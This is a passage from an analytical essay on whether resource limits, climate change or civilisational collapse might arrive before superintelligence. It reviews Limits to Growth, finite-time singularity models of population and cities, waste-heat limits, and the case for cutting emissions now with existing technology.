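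By December 2026, nearly three of the seven years had passed without a general collapse. Nebel and colleagues had pointed to recent falls in the human development index and in education as possible signs of a turning point. But those falls coincided with the Covid-19 pandemic, and the global human development index has since recovered. The successor model Earth4All, which other researchers released in 2022, no longer concentrates on sharp declines. In its pessimistic scenario, "Too little too late", well-being declines gradually as climate damage and social tension increase.

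### Failed predictions and substitutes

Herrington shows that the turning points in the scenarios of *The Limits to Growth* come after 2000. Critics often say the book predicted that resources would run out by 1990, a false claim that Herrington traces to a 1972 review. The book did forecast that most important nonrenewable resources would be extremely costly within a hundred years, or by 2072, if demand kept growing exponentially.

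Other forecasts have been less accurate. The 2004 synopsis predicted that oil production would peak "probably within the next decade", but the world now produces more oil than it did then. Jorgen Randers, one of the original team, conceded in 2000 that fossil fuels had proved more plentiful than the standard run assumed. He came to expect pollution, especially greenhouse gases, to stop growth instead. This is a reasonable response to the evidence, but it changes the argument a great deal, because the world would have to choose to leave fuel unburned rather than replace fuel that was running out.

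Economists objected more generally that the model lacked prices. When something becomes scarce, its price rises, people use less of it, and inventors look for substitutes. Meadows and colleagues reply that World3 already moves capital almost immediately to where it is needed, faster than real markets do. Herrington adds that prices leave out much of the social cost of pollution and depletion. Her reply is strong for pollution, which is often free to the polluter, but weaker for metals and fuels, whose owners have a strong incentive to charge more when supplies run low.

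Solar power is the best example of a substitute, and lithium-ion batteries have become cheaper about as fast as solar panels. Both need metals but don't burn them, so people can in principle recycle the metals. This weakens the standard run's central mechanism, in which energy becomes steadily harder to obtain.

The physicist Tom Murphy describes an "energy trap" on his blog Do the Math. Societies put off replacing fossil fuels while these fuels are cheap, and start in earnest only when supplies decline. But building the replacement takes a lot of energy upfront, so people have to give up some of the energy they have left when it is already running short. Murphy doubts that politicians could maintain such a sacrifice for decades.

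The severity of the trap depends on how long the new equipment takes to generate as much energy as was used to make it. Suppose a country replaces 2% of its energy supply each year. If the equipment takes one year, roughly the figure for modern solar panels, construction uses 2% of the annual supply, which is a nuisance. If it takes five years, because the country also needs batteries, power lines and new factories, construction uses 10%, which would be a serious political problem. Either way, the trap is a good argument for starting before supplies fall.

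Murphy also calculates that wind and solar would need over a century to replace present energy use at their recent rate of expansion. This assumes linear growth, but solar power has been growing exponentially and, if that continued, would replace present energy use in the early 2040s. Murphy is right that exponential growth can't last forever, but solar growth would have to level off early for the replacement to take a century.

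Murphy's longest-range argument is his most secure but the least relevant here. Resource use growing at 2.3% a year increases tenfold every century and ten-thousandfold in 400 years, which is impossible on one planet. But this shows only that growth must stop within the next few centuries, and nearly everyone who expects a superintelligence expects it long before then. Murphy also wants people to treat collapse as the most likely outcome partly because he hopes that taking the risk seriously will help prevent it.

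### Energy for the computers

Resource limits might also stop the singularity directly, by depriving its computers of electricity. Lahoz-Beltra (2014) argues this in *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor*. "Noosphere" is an old term for the sphere of human thought, which he equates with the internet. He starts from an estimate that the internet used as much power as 30 nuclear plants produce, or 2% of the world's electricity. By 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, it would need the output of 990 plants, or 66% of the world's electricity, and by about 2062 it would need all of it.

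His figures don't follow from his model. He assumes that information on the internet grows exponentially, but he has power demand rising in a straight line, by 30 power plants a year from 2012. If power use had grown in step with information that doubled every two years, the internet would have consumed all the world's electricity by about 2023. It came nowhere near that, because engineers made computing and storage much more efficient. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024.

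Lahoz-Beltra allows for this possibility. He concludes that the singularity is out of reach with the technology of 2014 and expects that it will first require a new kind of computer. He also sketches an internet that adjusts its size to the available power, using the equations ecologists apply to predators and prey. When electricity, the prey, becomes scarce, the internet shrinks until supply recovers.

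Although the arithmetic is wrong, efficiency does have to keep improving if computing is to keep growing much faster than the electricity supply. But AI now uses a small enough share of the world's electricity that a global shortage is unlikely to stop it soon. Local shortages of grid connections or chips could slow it, and so could an industrial decline that interrupted the supply of either. That last possibility depends on the collapse happening first, so it isn't a reason to expect one.

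### Discoveries that get harder

Tainter, the archaeologist who defined collapse as a rapid loss of complexity, explains it without assuming that resources run out. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), he argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for example by adding officials, specialists and infrastructure. This takes energy and labour. People tend to adopt the easiest and most effective solutions first, so each further increase in complexity brings a smaller benefit. Eventually a society uses so much energy and labour to maintain itself that it has little left for the next drought or invasion.

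Tainter applied the same reasoning to research. If the easy discoveries come first, a society that relies on innovation to escape its limits has to devote ever more people to research. Murphy offers an informal test of whether innovation is speeding up. A visitor from 1900 to 1960 would find cars, planes, televisions and nuclear power, while a visitor from 1960 to 2020 would find better computers and telephones but much less that looked like magic. The comparison is fair for kitchens and transport, but it ends just too early to include AI systems that hold conversations and write software, which a visitor from 1960 would surely find magical.

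*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats the rate of technical progress as the number of researchers multiplied by how much each contributes, called research productivity. For the United States as a whole, research productivity has fallen by about 5% a year since the 1930s, halving every 13 years. Progress continued because the country kept adding researchers. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

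AI could offset this by supplying enormous amounts of research labour. How much that would help depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. By estimates for the whole American economy, each 1% of progress makes the next 1% about 3% harder. If AI caused a one-time tenfold increase in research labour in an economy whose technology was improving by 1.7% a year, progress would at first be ten times as fast. But it would also use up the easier ideas ten times as fast, and after about 17 years the rate would be back to 1.7%. By then the economy would have made around 43 years' worth of progress at the original rate.

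That gain is large enough to decide the outcome if the timing is close, but it is well short of the steady tenfold acceleration that Amodei expects in biology. AI research labour would have to keep growing to sustain that pace.

The outlook is much better in a field like computer chips. Transistor density grew by about 35% a year while research productivity fell by about 7% a year, so each 1% of progress made the next only about 0.2% harder. A tenfold increase in research labour would produce a great deal of progress there. It isn't clear whether batteries, carbon removal and recycling are more like chips or more like the economy as a whole. The low price of solar panels is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how quickly research in these fields gets harder. Separately, the returns to AI research itself largely determine whether the supply of artificial researchers can keep growing.

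That supply also needs chips and electricity. If a resource shortage stopped people from adding computers, it would stop them from adding artificial researchers too, and the diminishing returns would slow progress again.

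## The case that accelerating growth leads to both outcomes

Another group of writers, many of them physicists, sees superintelligence and collapse as alternative outcomes of one process, rather than as separate developments where the result depends on which comes first. More people have more ideas, the ideas support more people and more production, and growth speeds up until it can't continue in the same form. It might then give way to a technological leap, a collapse or a deliberate turn to stability. On this view *A* and *C* in the timing condition are linked, because the growth that brings superintelligence nearer also brings collapse nearer.

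### How growth can become infinite

Ordinary compound growth never becomes infinite. At 2% a year a population doubles about every 35 years, for as long as the growth lasts. The result is different if the growth rate itself rises with the total. Suppose a quantity *x* grows according to

*dx*/*dt* = *k* *x*^(1+*δ*)

where *k* is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by *x* gives the growth rate, *k* *x*^*δ*. If *δ* is zero, the rate is constant and the growth is exponential. If *δ* is above zero, the rate rises as *x* rises. Starting from *x₀* at time zero, integration gives

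*x*^(−*δ*) = *x₀*^(−*δ*) − *δkt*

As *t* increases, the right-hand side falls to zero, and at that moment *x* is infinite. The date is

*t*_c = 1 / (*δ* *k* *x₀*^*δ*) = 1 / (*δ* *g₀*)

where *g₀* is the growth rate at the start. A population growing at 2% a year with *δ* = 1 would become infinite after 50 years. Its first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, the next 6.25, and all the doublings together fit into half a century. With *δ* = 0.1 the same population would have 500 years.

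Mathematicians call this date a finite-time singularity. No real population can be infinite, so the equation must stop holding before then. The mathematics doesn't show what replaces the equation, and this kind of singularity need not involve intelligent machines.

### The population formula for 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this kind to 24 estimates of world population, covering the years from the time of Christ to 1958. Their best fit was

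*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

This corresponds to a *δ* of about 1.01 and an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the exact day a joke, noting that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The stated margin of error was five and a half years either way.

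The table compares the formula's value at the start of each year with the actual population. The population figures up to 1999 are milestones listed in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001), and the last comes from Gibbs.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
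| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6 |
| 2026 | 205 | over 8 |

For more than thirty years the forecast looked good and, if anything, too low. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. After that, the formula's predictions rose above the actual population, and the gap widened.

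The problem was visible in the growth rate much earlier. According to Johansen and Sornette, the rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1970. Between 1974 and 1987 population grew by about 1.7% a year, when the formula required 2.1%. Population had started above the curve and took time to fall back to it, so anyone who checked only the totals would have noticed the failure nearly twenty years late.

The formula failed because people chose to have fewer children, a possibility that Cohen says von Foerster left out. In the fitted equation, a larger population always grows faster. Shendruk (2026) reports in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the global birth rate is now roughly half its 1960 level. The prediction fails even at the late end of its margin of error, because an infinite population by 2032 would require growth of about 18% a year now, and the population is growing by less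 than 1%.

Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster never expected the doomsday, and thought some form of social or ecological control would hold population in check. Von Foerster wrote that a stable population would require cutting the birth rate by about half. The birth rate has since fallen by roughly that much, though without the central control mechanism he imagined.

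### A change of regime around 2050

Johansen and Sornette revived the idea forty years later and extended it to the economy. They explain accelerating growth partly with a model by the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer assumes that for most of history, better technology increased the population while output per person stayed near subsistence. A larger population has more inventors, so technology's growth rate is proportional to population. Better technology then feeds more people, so population's growth rate is also proportional to its size. This is the equation above with *δ* = 1.

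Their simplest fit to population data from year 0 to 1998 put the singularity in 2078. When they added oscillations that speed up as the critical date approaches, the best fit moved to 2056, although another solution gave 2079. To test the result, they repeated the fit on eight versions of the data, adding or removing points at either end. Seven gave similar answers, from which they settled on 2052, plus or minus ten years. The eighth, which ended in 1970, gave a significantly different answer, even though it stops at the peak of the growth rate and so should show the acceleration most cleanly.

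Johansen and Sornette also found a critical date of about 2053 in two centuries of the Dow Jones share index, and similar dates in world output. The agreement is less impressive than it sounds. If people lived near subsistence for most of history, early world output is roughly population multiplied by a constant, so the output and population series are hardly independent. The share-price curve can also be checked against nearer dates. It put the Dow at 36,000–40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index ended 2020 at just under 31,000 and first closed above 40,000 in 2024, so it would have had to more than double in two years to reach 100,000 on schedule. Johansen and Sornette did warn readers to be very sceptical of the extrapolation.

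They knew that population growth was already slowing, but argued that real systems never reach a mathematical singularity because friction and finite size smooth it out. A coin spinning on a table, for example, rattles faster and faster until friction stops it. They therefore read the slowdown since 1970 as a sign that the transition had begun, about 80 years before the critical date. Those 80 years are only 4% of the two thousand years they studied.

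That could be true, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because both acceleration and deceleration count as support for it. Eighty years is also far too long a period for judging whether a remedy will arrive in time, even if it is short compared with two millennia. If the transition began in 1970, its first half-century has brought smaller families and slower growth, which is neither a singularity nor a collapse.

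Johansen and Sornette suggest several possible outcomes. In the gloomy one, damage to the Earth contributes to a severe recession, and rich communities live behind fortifications. Another is a smooth transition to ecologically integrated industry, in a society that values knowledge more than material wealth. Humanity might also colonise other planets and start a new period of acceleration, leading to another singularity some centuries later. None of these outcomes depends on superintelligent machines. Johansen and Sornette insist, however, that another innovation of the familiar kind can't prolong the present era, because innovation drives the acceleration.

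### Cities and ever-faster innovation

*Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, by Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), describes a similar problem on a smaller scale. They compared cities of different sizes in the United States, Europe and China, and used the scaling law that Klein (2007) sets out in *The Growth of Cities*:

*Y* = *Y₀* *N*^*β*

Here *N* is a city's population and *Y* is something it produces or contains. For wealth and innovation, *β* is about 1.2, so a city twice as large produces about 2.3 times as much. For infrastructure such as roads and cables, *β* is about 0.8, so the larger city needs only 1.7 times as much.

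To turn this into a theory of growth, they assume that a city uses its output either to maintain its present residents, at a cost *R* each per year, or to add new ones, at a cost *E* each. Then

*dN*/*dt* = (*Y₀*/*E*) *N*^*β* − (*R*/*E*) *N*

If *β* is below 1, maintenance eventually takes all the output and growth stops, as it does in an animal. EDF's *How do we bridge the gap between growing cities and finite resources?* (2013) contrasts cities with organisms in this respect. If *β* is above 1 and the city already produces more than its maintenance requires, output exceeds maintenance by a growing margin. The equation then approaches the earlier one, with *δ* = *β* − 1, and population becomes infinite in a finite time. In practice resources would run out first, and the city would stagnate or collapse.

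A major innovation can postpone this by changing the conditions and starting a new cycle. The physicist Geoffrey West, one of the team, gives iron, the Industrial Revolution and computers as examples in the Centre for Liveable Cities' *Growth, innovation, economies of scale and the pace of life*. He adds, "The catch however is that the time between those innovations gets shorter."

Bettencourt and colleagues take the length of a cycle to be proportional to *N*^−(*β*−1), where *N* is the city's population, so cycles get shorter as a city grows. With *β* = 1.2, a city that grows from 1 million to 20 million people has cycles about 45% shorter. Its population would have to grow 100,000-fold for cycles to become a tenth as long. Population growth alone therefore shortens cycles rather slowly. The equation contains no process that produces innovations, so the researchers have to restart it with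 new values each time one arrives.

Applying this to a whole civilisation is harder to justify than it looks. The exponents come mainly from comparing different cities, which doesn't show what happens to one place as it grows. A large city can be productive partly because it attracts ambitious people and businesses from elsewhere, which the world as a whole cannot do. Cities also grow by migration, but the world's population has to grow through births, and so far greater wealth has mostly gone with fewer births.

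### Burnout or awakening

Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett took that step in a hypothesis about why nobody has detected alien civilisations. They suggested that a planet-wide civilisation might behave like one of these cities, needing major innovations ever more often until it can no longer produce them in time. It would then suffer what they call "asymptotic burnout". Alternatively, it could recognise the danger and give up endless growth in favour of stability, which they call "homeostatic awakening". A stable civilisation would have little reason to spread across the galaxy, which would explain why we haven't detected one. The lack of detections has many other possible explanations, so it is very weak evidence for this hypothesis.

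*Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, August 2026) applies the hypothesis to the present and describes a "singularity crisis" in which AI, urban economies and the environment approach abrupt changes in the same historical period. Cities concentrate innovation and wealth, which speeds up both AI and economic growth. Both need energy, and using energy produces waste heat and, with present fuels, emissions that push the climate towards tipping points, thresholds past which feedbacks within parts of the Earth system drive their change. Zhang and colleagues think it plausible but not established that the AI and urban-economic singularities will coincide, and they accept that extending the argument from cities to civilisation is contestable.

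They consider expansion into space as another way out, but doubt that people could move fast enough. They prefer awakening, which they think requires a shared ability to foresee the consequences of growth. They therefore propose an online system in which people, institutions and AI models register predictions. The system would combine these into simulated futures, check them against events and reward the people and models that proved right. Users could search the future somewhat as they now search the web, for example to look up the weather and rush-hour traffic in Beijing on the evening of 5 July 2050.

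Aggregating forecasts can't answer the first half of that question, because forecasters can't predict a particular day's weather decades ahead. Predictions about emissions or energy prices are more promising. Meadows and colleagues identified the delay in noticing a limit as one cause of overshoot, and better foresight could shorten that delay. It would do less to shorten the delay in responding, since the world has been slow to respond even though *The Limits to Growth* was published over fifty years ago.

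The city equation implies that if superintelligence is the next major innovation, it will only delay collapse, and society will need another innovation sooner than before. Good's "last invention" might avoid this problem, because a superintelligence could make the later innovations itself, and very quickly. But a civilisation growing that fast would soon meet a physical limit.

### Waste heat

That limit is central to *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026). Naudé, an economist, thinks the growth that began with the Industrial Revolution will end within 400 years. Unlike the other theories, this one doesn't require growth to accelerate, because steady growth is enough to reach the limit. The world economy grew by an average of 1.84% a year between 1750 and 2023, doubling about every 38 years.

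Murphy, who made this calculation, also applied his 2.3% growth rate to waste heat. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. The world now uses about 18 terawatts, and after 400 years of such growth it would use more energy than the Earth absorbs from the Sun. The average temperature would be about 83°C. Clean energy from fusion or fission wouldn't help, since both release heat too. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, but the amount of sunlight would limit how much energy they could supply.

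Naudé then supposes that a superintelligence raises economic growth to 35% a year and growth in energy use to 31.5% a year. Waste heat would boil the oceans about 30 years later. (The paper also gives 26 years, but 30 follows from the stated growth in energy use.) The paper puts today's waste heat at about a thirtieth of the warming caused by carbon dioxide emissions. At that rate of growth, it would match that warming after about 11 years, so serious trouble would come long before the oceans boiled.

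This calculation is a useful warning for anyone who expects explosive growth to repair the climate, but it isn't a forecast. Naudé gets the energy figure by multiplying economic growth by an assumed correlation of 0.9, and a correlation doesn't measure how much energy each extra unit of output needs. A superintelligence would also presumably detect the warming of the oceans, and could slow its growth or move its industry into space. Still, the calculation shows that 35% growth can't continue on Earth for long if energy use keeps pace.

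The rest of the paper is less convincing. Naudé argues that the Industrial Revolution required six improbable steps, so early economic output should follow a curve with an exponent of six. The accepted data give an exponent of 0.6. Naudé then calculates the output figures that would give six and presents them as reconstructed estimates. In another argument, Naudé treats the present as a random moment in the life of industrial civilisation and finds a 95% chance that it will last between 8 and about 12,700 more years, a range consistent with almost any view of the coming century.

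### Other curves, and a shrinking population

Long historical series are easy to fit, so the same history is compatible with a singularity in 2026, one in 2100, or none at all. *End of the world in 2026?* suggests moving von Foerster's doomsday from 2026 to 2100 and raising the exponent from 0.99 to 1.17, which also matches the population data reasonably well. *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* adds a resource limit and gets a reasonable fit with no doomsday. Johansen and Sornette cite the economist Robin Hanson, who matched world output by adding three exponential curves, for hunting, farming and industry, none of which ever becomes infinite.

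The estimated date also depends on the period the data cover. Von Foerster's data ended in 1958 and gave 2026. Johansen and Sornette added forty years of data, used a more elaborate curve and got 2052. Neither date is precise enough to show whether a sustainable transition would come before collapse, because a difference of ten years could change the answer.

Population growth is unlikely to accelerate again soon. The United Nations expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026). An August 2026 study by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author projects a peak of 9 billion in 2056, as the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻 reported in *新研究* (2026). That year falls inside Johansen and Sornette's window. They could fairly call a shrinking population a new regime, but it would be a much less dramatic change than their equation suggests.

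In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) argues that slower population growth cancelled the singularity by breaking the loop in which better technology led to more inventors. AI might restore the loop by letting money buy artificial researchers. This is consistent with one of Johansen and Sornette's models, in which population is constant and progress depends on existing knowledge and capital, each raised to some power. A finite-time singularity is still possible in that model if the two exponents add up to more than 1.

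Bloom and colleagues' estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find give a rough idea of what that requires. For the American economy as a whole, the exponent on knowledge is about −2, so the exponent on capital would have to exceed 3. Doubling the computers and laboratories would have to produce more than eight times as much research, which is hard to believe. For computer chips, the exponent on knowledge is about 0.8, so an exponent on capital of just over 0.2 would be enough. Accelerating growth could therefore return in computing while the human population shrinks and most other technologies improve slowly.

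## The case for acting now with existing technology

If a superintelligence arrived while farms, factories and power grids were still improving slowly, years of building would be needed before its ideas did much good. Many people who work on climate change conclude that the building should start now, with existing technology. They think a sustainable transition needs deployment and political support more than new intelligence, and that waiting for a superintelligence is a mistake even if one is coming. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence Won’t Solve Climate Change* accepts that current policies fall short of the targets, but attributes the shortfall to problems that are "overwhelmingly ones that AI cannot fix".

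### Arriving too late

*Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument about timing. The argument applies both to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, and to superintelligence, which is more capable.

In a recent paper, Alan Chan and others, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, predict that AI systems will do all AI research by 2028 and that an intelligence explosion will quickly follow. Hattiangadi and colleagues object that nobody has a roadmap. Progress depends on model designs, chips, data and training environments, any of which could become a bottleneck. An intelligence explosion might also need new breakthroughs in cognitive science. They call the expectation that AGI will arrive soon "baseless", and see little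 reason to think people could build it in time to solve the climate crisis.

"Baseless" is too strong. Engineers trained today's language models without knowing everything the models would be able to do, so they can evidently make progress without a roadmap. The lack of a roadmap makes the arrival date of superintelligence uncertain, but it doesn't make an early date very unlikely. The climate advice from Hattiangadi and colleagues depends only on that uncertainty. Someone who gave superintelligence an even chance of arriving by 2030 would still want a plan in case it didn't.

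Their deadline is also tight enough to matter to people who disagree with them about AI. They say emissions have to fall by 18% before the end of the decade for even a slim chance of avoiding climate catastrophe. From today's level, that is a fall of nearly 5% a year for four years, with each year's fall roughly matching the one the pandemic caused in 2020. If Chan and colleagues are right that superintelligence will arrive in 2028, there would be about two years to design, finance, approve and build its remedies. Nearly all of the cut would still have to come from equipment that people can already buy.

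Missing that 2030 target would mean more warming and a harder task afterwards, but it would not itself be a collapse. A superintelligence that came too late to meet the target might still prevent something worse.

### What people can already buy

Solar and wind produced about 15% of the world's electricity in 2024, and renewables made up over 90% of the generating capacity added that year. In the first half of 2025, solar and wind output grew by more than electricity demand, and renewables produced more electricity than coal. Battery packs cost over 90% less than in 2010, which makes it much cheaper to store solar power for the evening. About a quarter of the new cars sold in 2025 were electric or plug-in hybrids, and in China about half were.

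These figures slightly overstate the progress of the transition, because most of the energy people use still isn't electricity, and a petrol car sold in 2025 may still be on the road in 2040.

Cheap equipment also hasn't reached everyone who could use it. Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, point out that Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources but received less than 2% of clean energy investment in 2023. This is partly because investors see poorer countries as risky and have little information about how projects there have performed, and better solar panels would do very little to change that.

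The claim that the technology already exists is weakest outside electricity and cars. Making cement releases carbon dioxide from the limestone itself, so clean power alone can't stop it. Steelmakers can replace coal with hydrogen, but hydrogen made with clean electricity is expensive. Batteries are too heavy for long flights, and low-carbon jet fuel costs at least twice as much as regular jet fuel.

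To reach net zero in 2050, people would have to remove as much greenhouse gas as they emit. Stern and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that almost half of the necessary emissions cuts would come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. The agency had lowered this share to around 35% by 2023, but it also found that the cuts needed by 2030 depend on technologies already on the market. A superintelligence that arrived in the 2030s could therefore be very useful for cement and aviation, provided that people had meanwhile made the cuts that existing technologies allow.

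### Abundance or collapse without superintelligence

The think tank RethinkX, co-founded by the technology forecaster Tony Seba, argued in its 2021 report *Rethinking Climate Change* that three groups of existing technologies could eliminate over 90% of net emissions within 15 years: solar, wind and batteries; self-driving electric taxis; and proteins brewed by microbes. RethinkX reasons that once a new product is much cheaper than an old one, its sales follow an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first and then very fast, and the old industry fails within a decade or two.

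An earlier RethinkX report, *Rethinking Humanity* (2020), applied this to civilisation as a whole. It forecast that costs would fall at least tenfold in energy, transport, food, information and materials. Societies that adapted their institutions would enjoy abundance, while those that kept the old ones would risk collapse.

The systems theorist Nafeez Ahmed, who has worked with RethinkX, calls this turning point a "planetary phase shift". He borrows the ecologist C. S. Holling's adaptive cycle, in which a system such as a forest grows, becomes rigid, breaks down and reorganises. In Ahmed's view, industrial civilisation is starting to break down while a possible successor grows within it, and the outcome depends on how people govern the new technologies. As in the theories of accelerating growth, the same process can lead to collapse or renewal, but in Ahmed's account AI is only one of several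 technologies involved and the transition doesn't require a superintelligence.

Solar panels and batteries have followed the predicted curve fairly well, but the other technologies are behind. Self-driving taxis operate in only some cities, and microbe-brewed protein is still a niche product. Global emissions were at a record high in 2024, and would have to shrink by about a fifth every year to fall by 90% between 2026 and 2036. A slow start is consistent with a forecast based on S-curves, which are flat at the beginning, but it is also consistent with the technologies never taking off.

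### Inventions and political power

RethinkX at least treats institutions as part of the problem. Noah Gordon complains in Jacobin that the people building AI have hardly thought about how technology and political economy affect each other. Gordon accepts that AI could bring astonishing breakthroughs well before 2050. But an invention doesn't by itself change who holds power or what they gain from using it, and these may not change fast enough to prevent a catastrophe. Competition also makes it hard for even a well-meaning AI company to slow down.

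The vaguer promises about AI remind Gordon of the economist William Nordhaus, whose climate models gave much less weight to future costs than to present ones. In 2013 Nordhaus simply assumed a "backstop technology" that could replace all fossil fuels. In more recent models used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body on climate, carbon removal grows about a thousandfold in two or three decades.

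A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, so carbon removal would have to double every two to three years. Solar power has grown about that fast, but partly because people want to buy electricity. Few people want to buy carbon removal, so governments would have to pay for it or make companies pay.

Inventions sometimes get round politics. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, largely because households and factories wanted to escape expensive and unreliable grid power. But as they left, the grid's fixed costs fell on the remaining customers, many of whom couldn't afford panels. Cheap technology works best when the buyer gets the benefit. It does much less to get a power line built when the neighbours oppose it, or to close a coal plant whose owner expects another twenty years of revenue.

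Jacobin proposes bringing AI under public control. This would let a government put AI to useful work that makes no profit, but wouldn't guarantee that the government would do so, since state-owned companies already produce about half of the world's oil.

### What ordinary AI could save

People who want to act now can also use existing AI. Stern and colleagues estimate that it could cut yearly emissions in 2035 by 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent across three sectors: power, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles. Together, these sectors emitted about 27 billion tonnes in 2023.

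They first rated each low-carbon product on whether people can afford it, want it and can easily get it. Each rating had five levels, which makes 125 possible combinations. They matched every combination to a point on an S-shaped adoption curve drawn from the history of similar technologies. Then they judged how AI would change the ratings by 2035 and used the curve to estimate the extra adoption. For power and vehicles, they also estimated how much more efficiently AI would let people use the equipment.

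The power sector saves 1.8 billion tonnes, because better forecasting and grid management raise the useful output of solar and wind plants by up to 20%. Vehicles save 0.5–0.6 billion, mostly because more people share rides and cars. Savings in meat and dairy range from 0.9 to 3.0 billion. In the most ambitious case, AI makes alternative proteins tastier and as cheap as meat and dairy, and they reach 27–50% of the market, compared with 8–14% otherwise.

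More than half of the highest total therefore depends on a very rapid change in what people eat. This is the weakest part of the estimate, since AI can find a better protein that people still don't want to eat. The power figure may also be too high. Forecasting doesn't increase the amount of wind, so much of the gain would have to come from electricity that grids now waste, and most large grids waste well under a tenth of their solar and wind output. That waste could grow as countries add more solar and wind, which would give AI more to save.

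Stern and colleagues compare these savings with the 0.4–1.6 billion tonnes of emissions added by data centres and conclude that AI can save more than it adds. Their estimate leaves out rebound effects, such as people driving more because AI has made driving cheaper, and any help AI gives to high-emission industries. It also leaves out savings in other sectors and any improvement in AI beyond its present form. Even if the estimate is right, the savings would close only 36% of the gap between business as usual and an ambitious path for the three sectors. Stern and colleagues doubt that markets will direct AI towards public goods, so they want governments to do it.

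The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that wide adoption of existing AI applications could cut energy-related carbon dioxide emissions in 2035 by about 1.4 billion tonnes, or 5%. This is lower than the figure from Stern and colleagues, which even without meat and dairy would be 2.3–2.4 billion tonnes from only two sectors. The agency's estimate leaves out breakthroughs that AI might help scientists make, and the agency warned that adoption was not on course to reach the level it assumed. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, reach the opposite conclusion about AI's overall effect, using a model that links the economy to the climate.

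By both estimates of savings, ordinary AI could make a useful contribution to the transition but could not deliver it alone. Neither estimate has much bearing on superintelligence, but people could start making these savings now.

### Thirty years of promised technologies

Promising much better technology later can weaken emission cuts now, an effect called mitigation deterrence. McLaren and Markusson, in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, think this has been happening since international climate policy began. They divide the history of that policy into five phases, each with its own favoured technologies and way of stating the goal.

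| Climate summit | How people stated the goal | Prominent technological promises |
|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stabilise greenhouse gases | Energy efficiency, forests that absorb carbon, nuclear power |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Percentage cuts in emissions | Efficiency, switching fuels, capturing carbon at power stations |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | A limit on the concentration of carbon dioxide | Carbon capture, at first mainly on fossil fuel plants |
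| Durban and Doha, 2011–2012 | A total budget for emissions | Burning plants for energy and storing the carbon |
| Paris, 2015 | A limit on temperature | Several kinds of carbon removal, with sunlight reflection likely to follow |

Most of these promises delivered little. Britain's nuclear revival of the 1990s produced one additional plant. Economic growth offset much of the gain from efficiency. Companies captured very little carbon and used much of it to push more oil out of the ground. Some power companies won approval for new fossil fuel plants by promising that the plants would be ready for carbon capture later.

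Computer modelling helped to spread promises about future technology. Many climate policy models calculate the cheapest way to reach a goal and discount future costs, so a dollar spent later counts for less than a dollar spent today. In a hypothetical example, removing a tonne of carbon dioxide will cost $300 in fifty years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the model counts that as about $26 now. It will select the future removal over a present cut that costs $50, even though nobody has yet built the industry to do it.

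McLaren and Markusson don't think the delay is always intentional. They worry that politicians exaggerate these promises to ease pressure for other climate action, but also that scientists and modellers cause delay by proposing technologies in good faith. Superintelligence would be an especially convenient promise because nobody knows its limits, whereas carbon capture has a known cost and needs somewhere to store the carbon.

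Their history can't establish how much the promises mattered, because we don't know what would have happened without them. Politicians dislike expensive and unpopular policies, and might have found other excuses to avoid them. The examples also come mostly from Britain, which has cut its territorial emissions by about half since 1990. Including solar power and batteries, which were once promises too and have since become cheap, would make the record look less like one of failure.

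In 2020, McLaren published a preliminary estimate of how much warming promises of carbon removal could cause. He considered removal that replaces emissions cuts but never happens, side effects that add emissions, and cuts that people skip merely because they expect removal later. In the worst case, these added 1.4°C of warming. He had to assume how often promises would replace cuts, which is the point in dispute.

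### Testing whether a remedy makes people complacent

Experiments can at least test whether news of a technical remedy changes what people want. Most have used sunlight reflection as the remedy. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, randomly assigned 2,284 Americans to read about sunlight reflection, ordinary emission cuts, or racism. All participants also read about abortion and gene editing, to disguise the study's purpose. They could then donate money they had earned in the study to charity, click on a climate petition, and state their views on a carbon tax.

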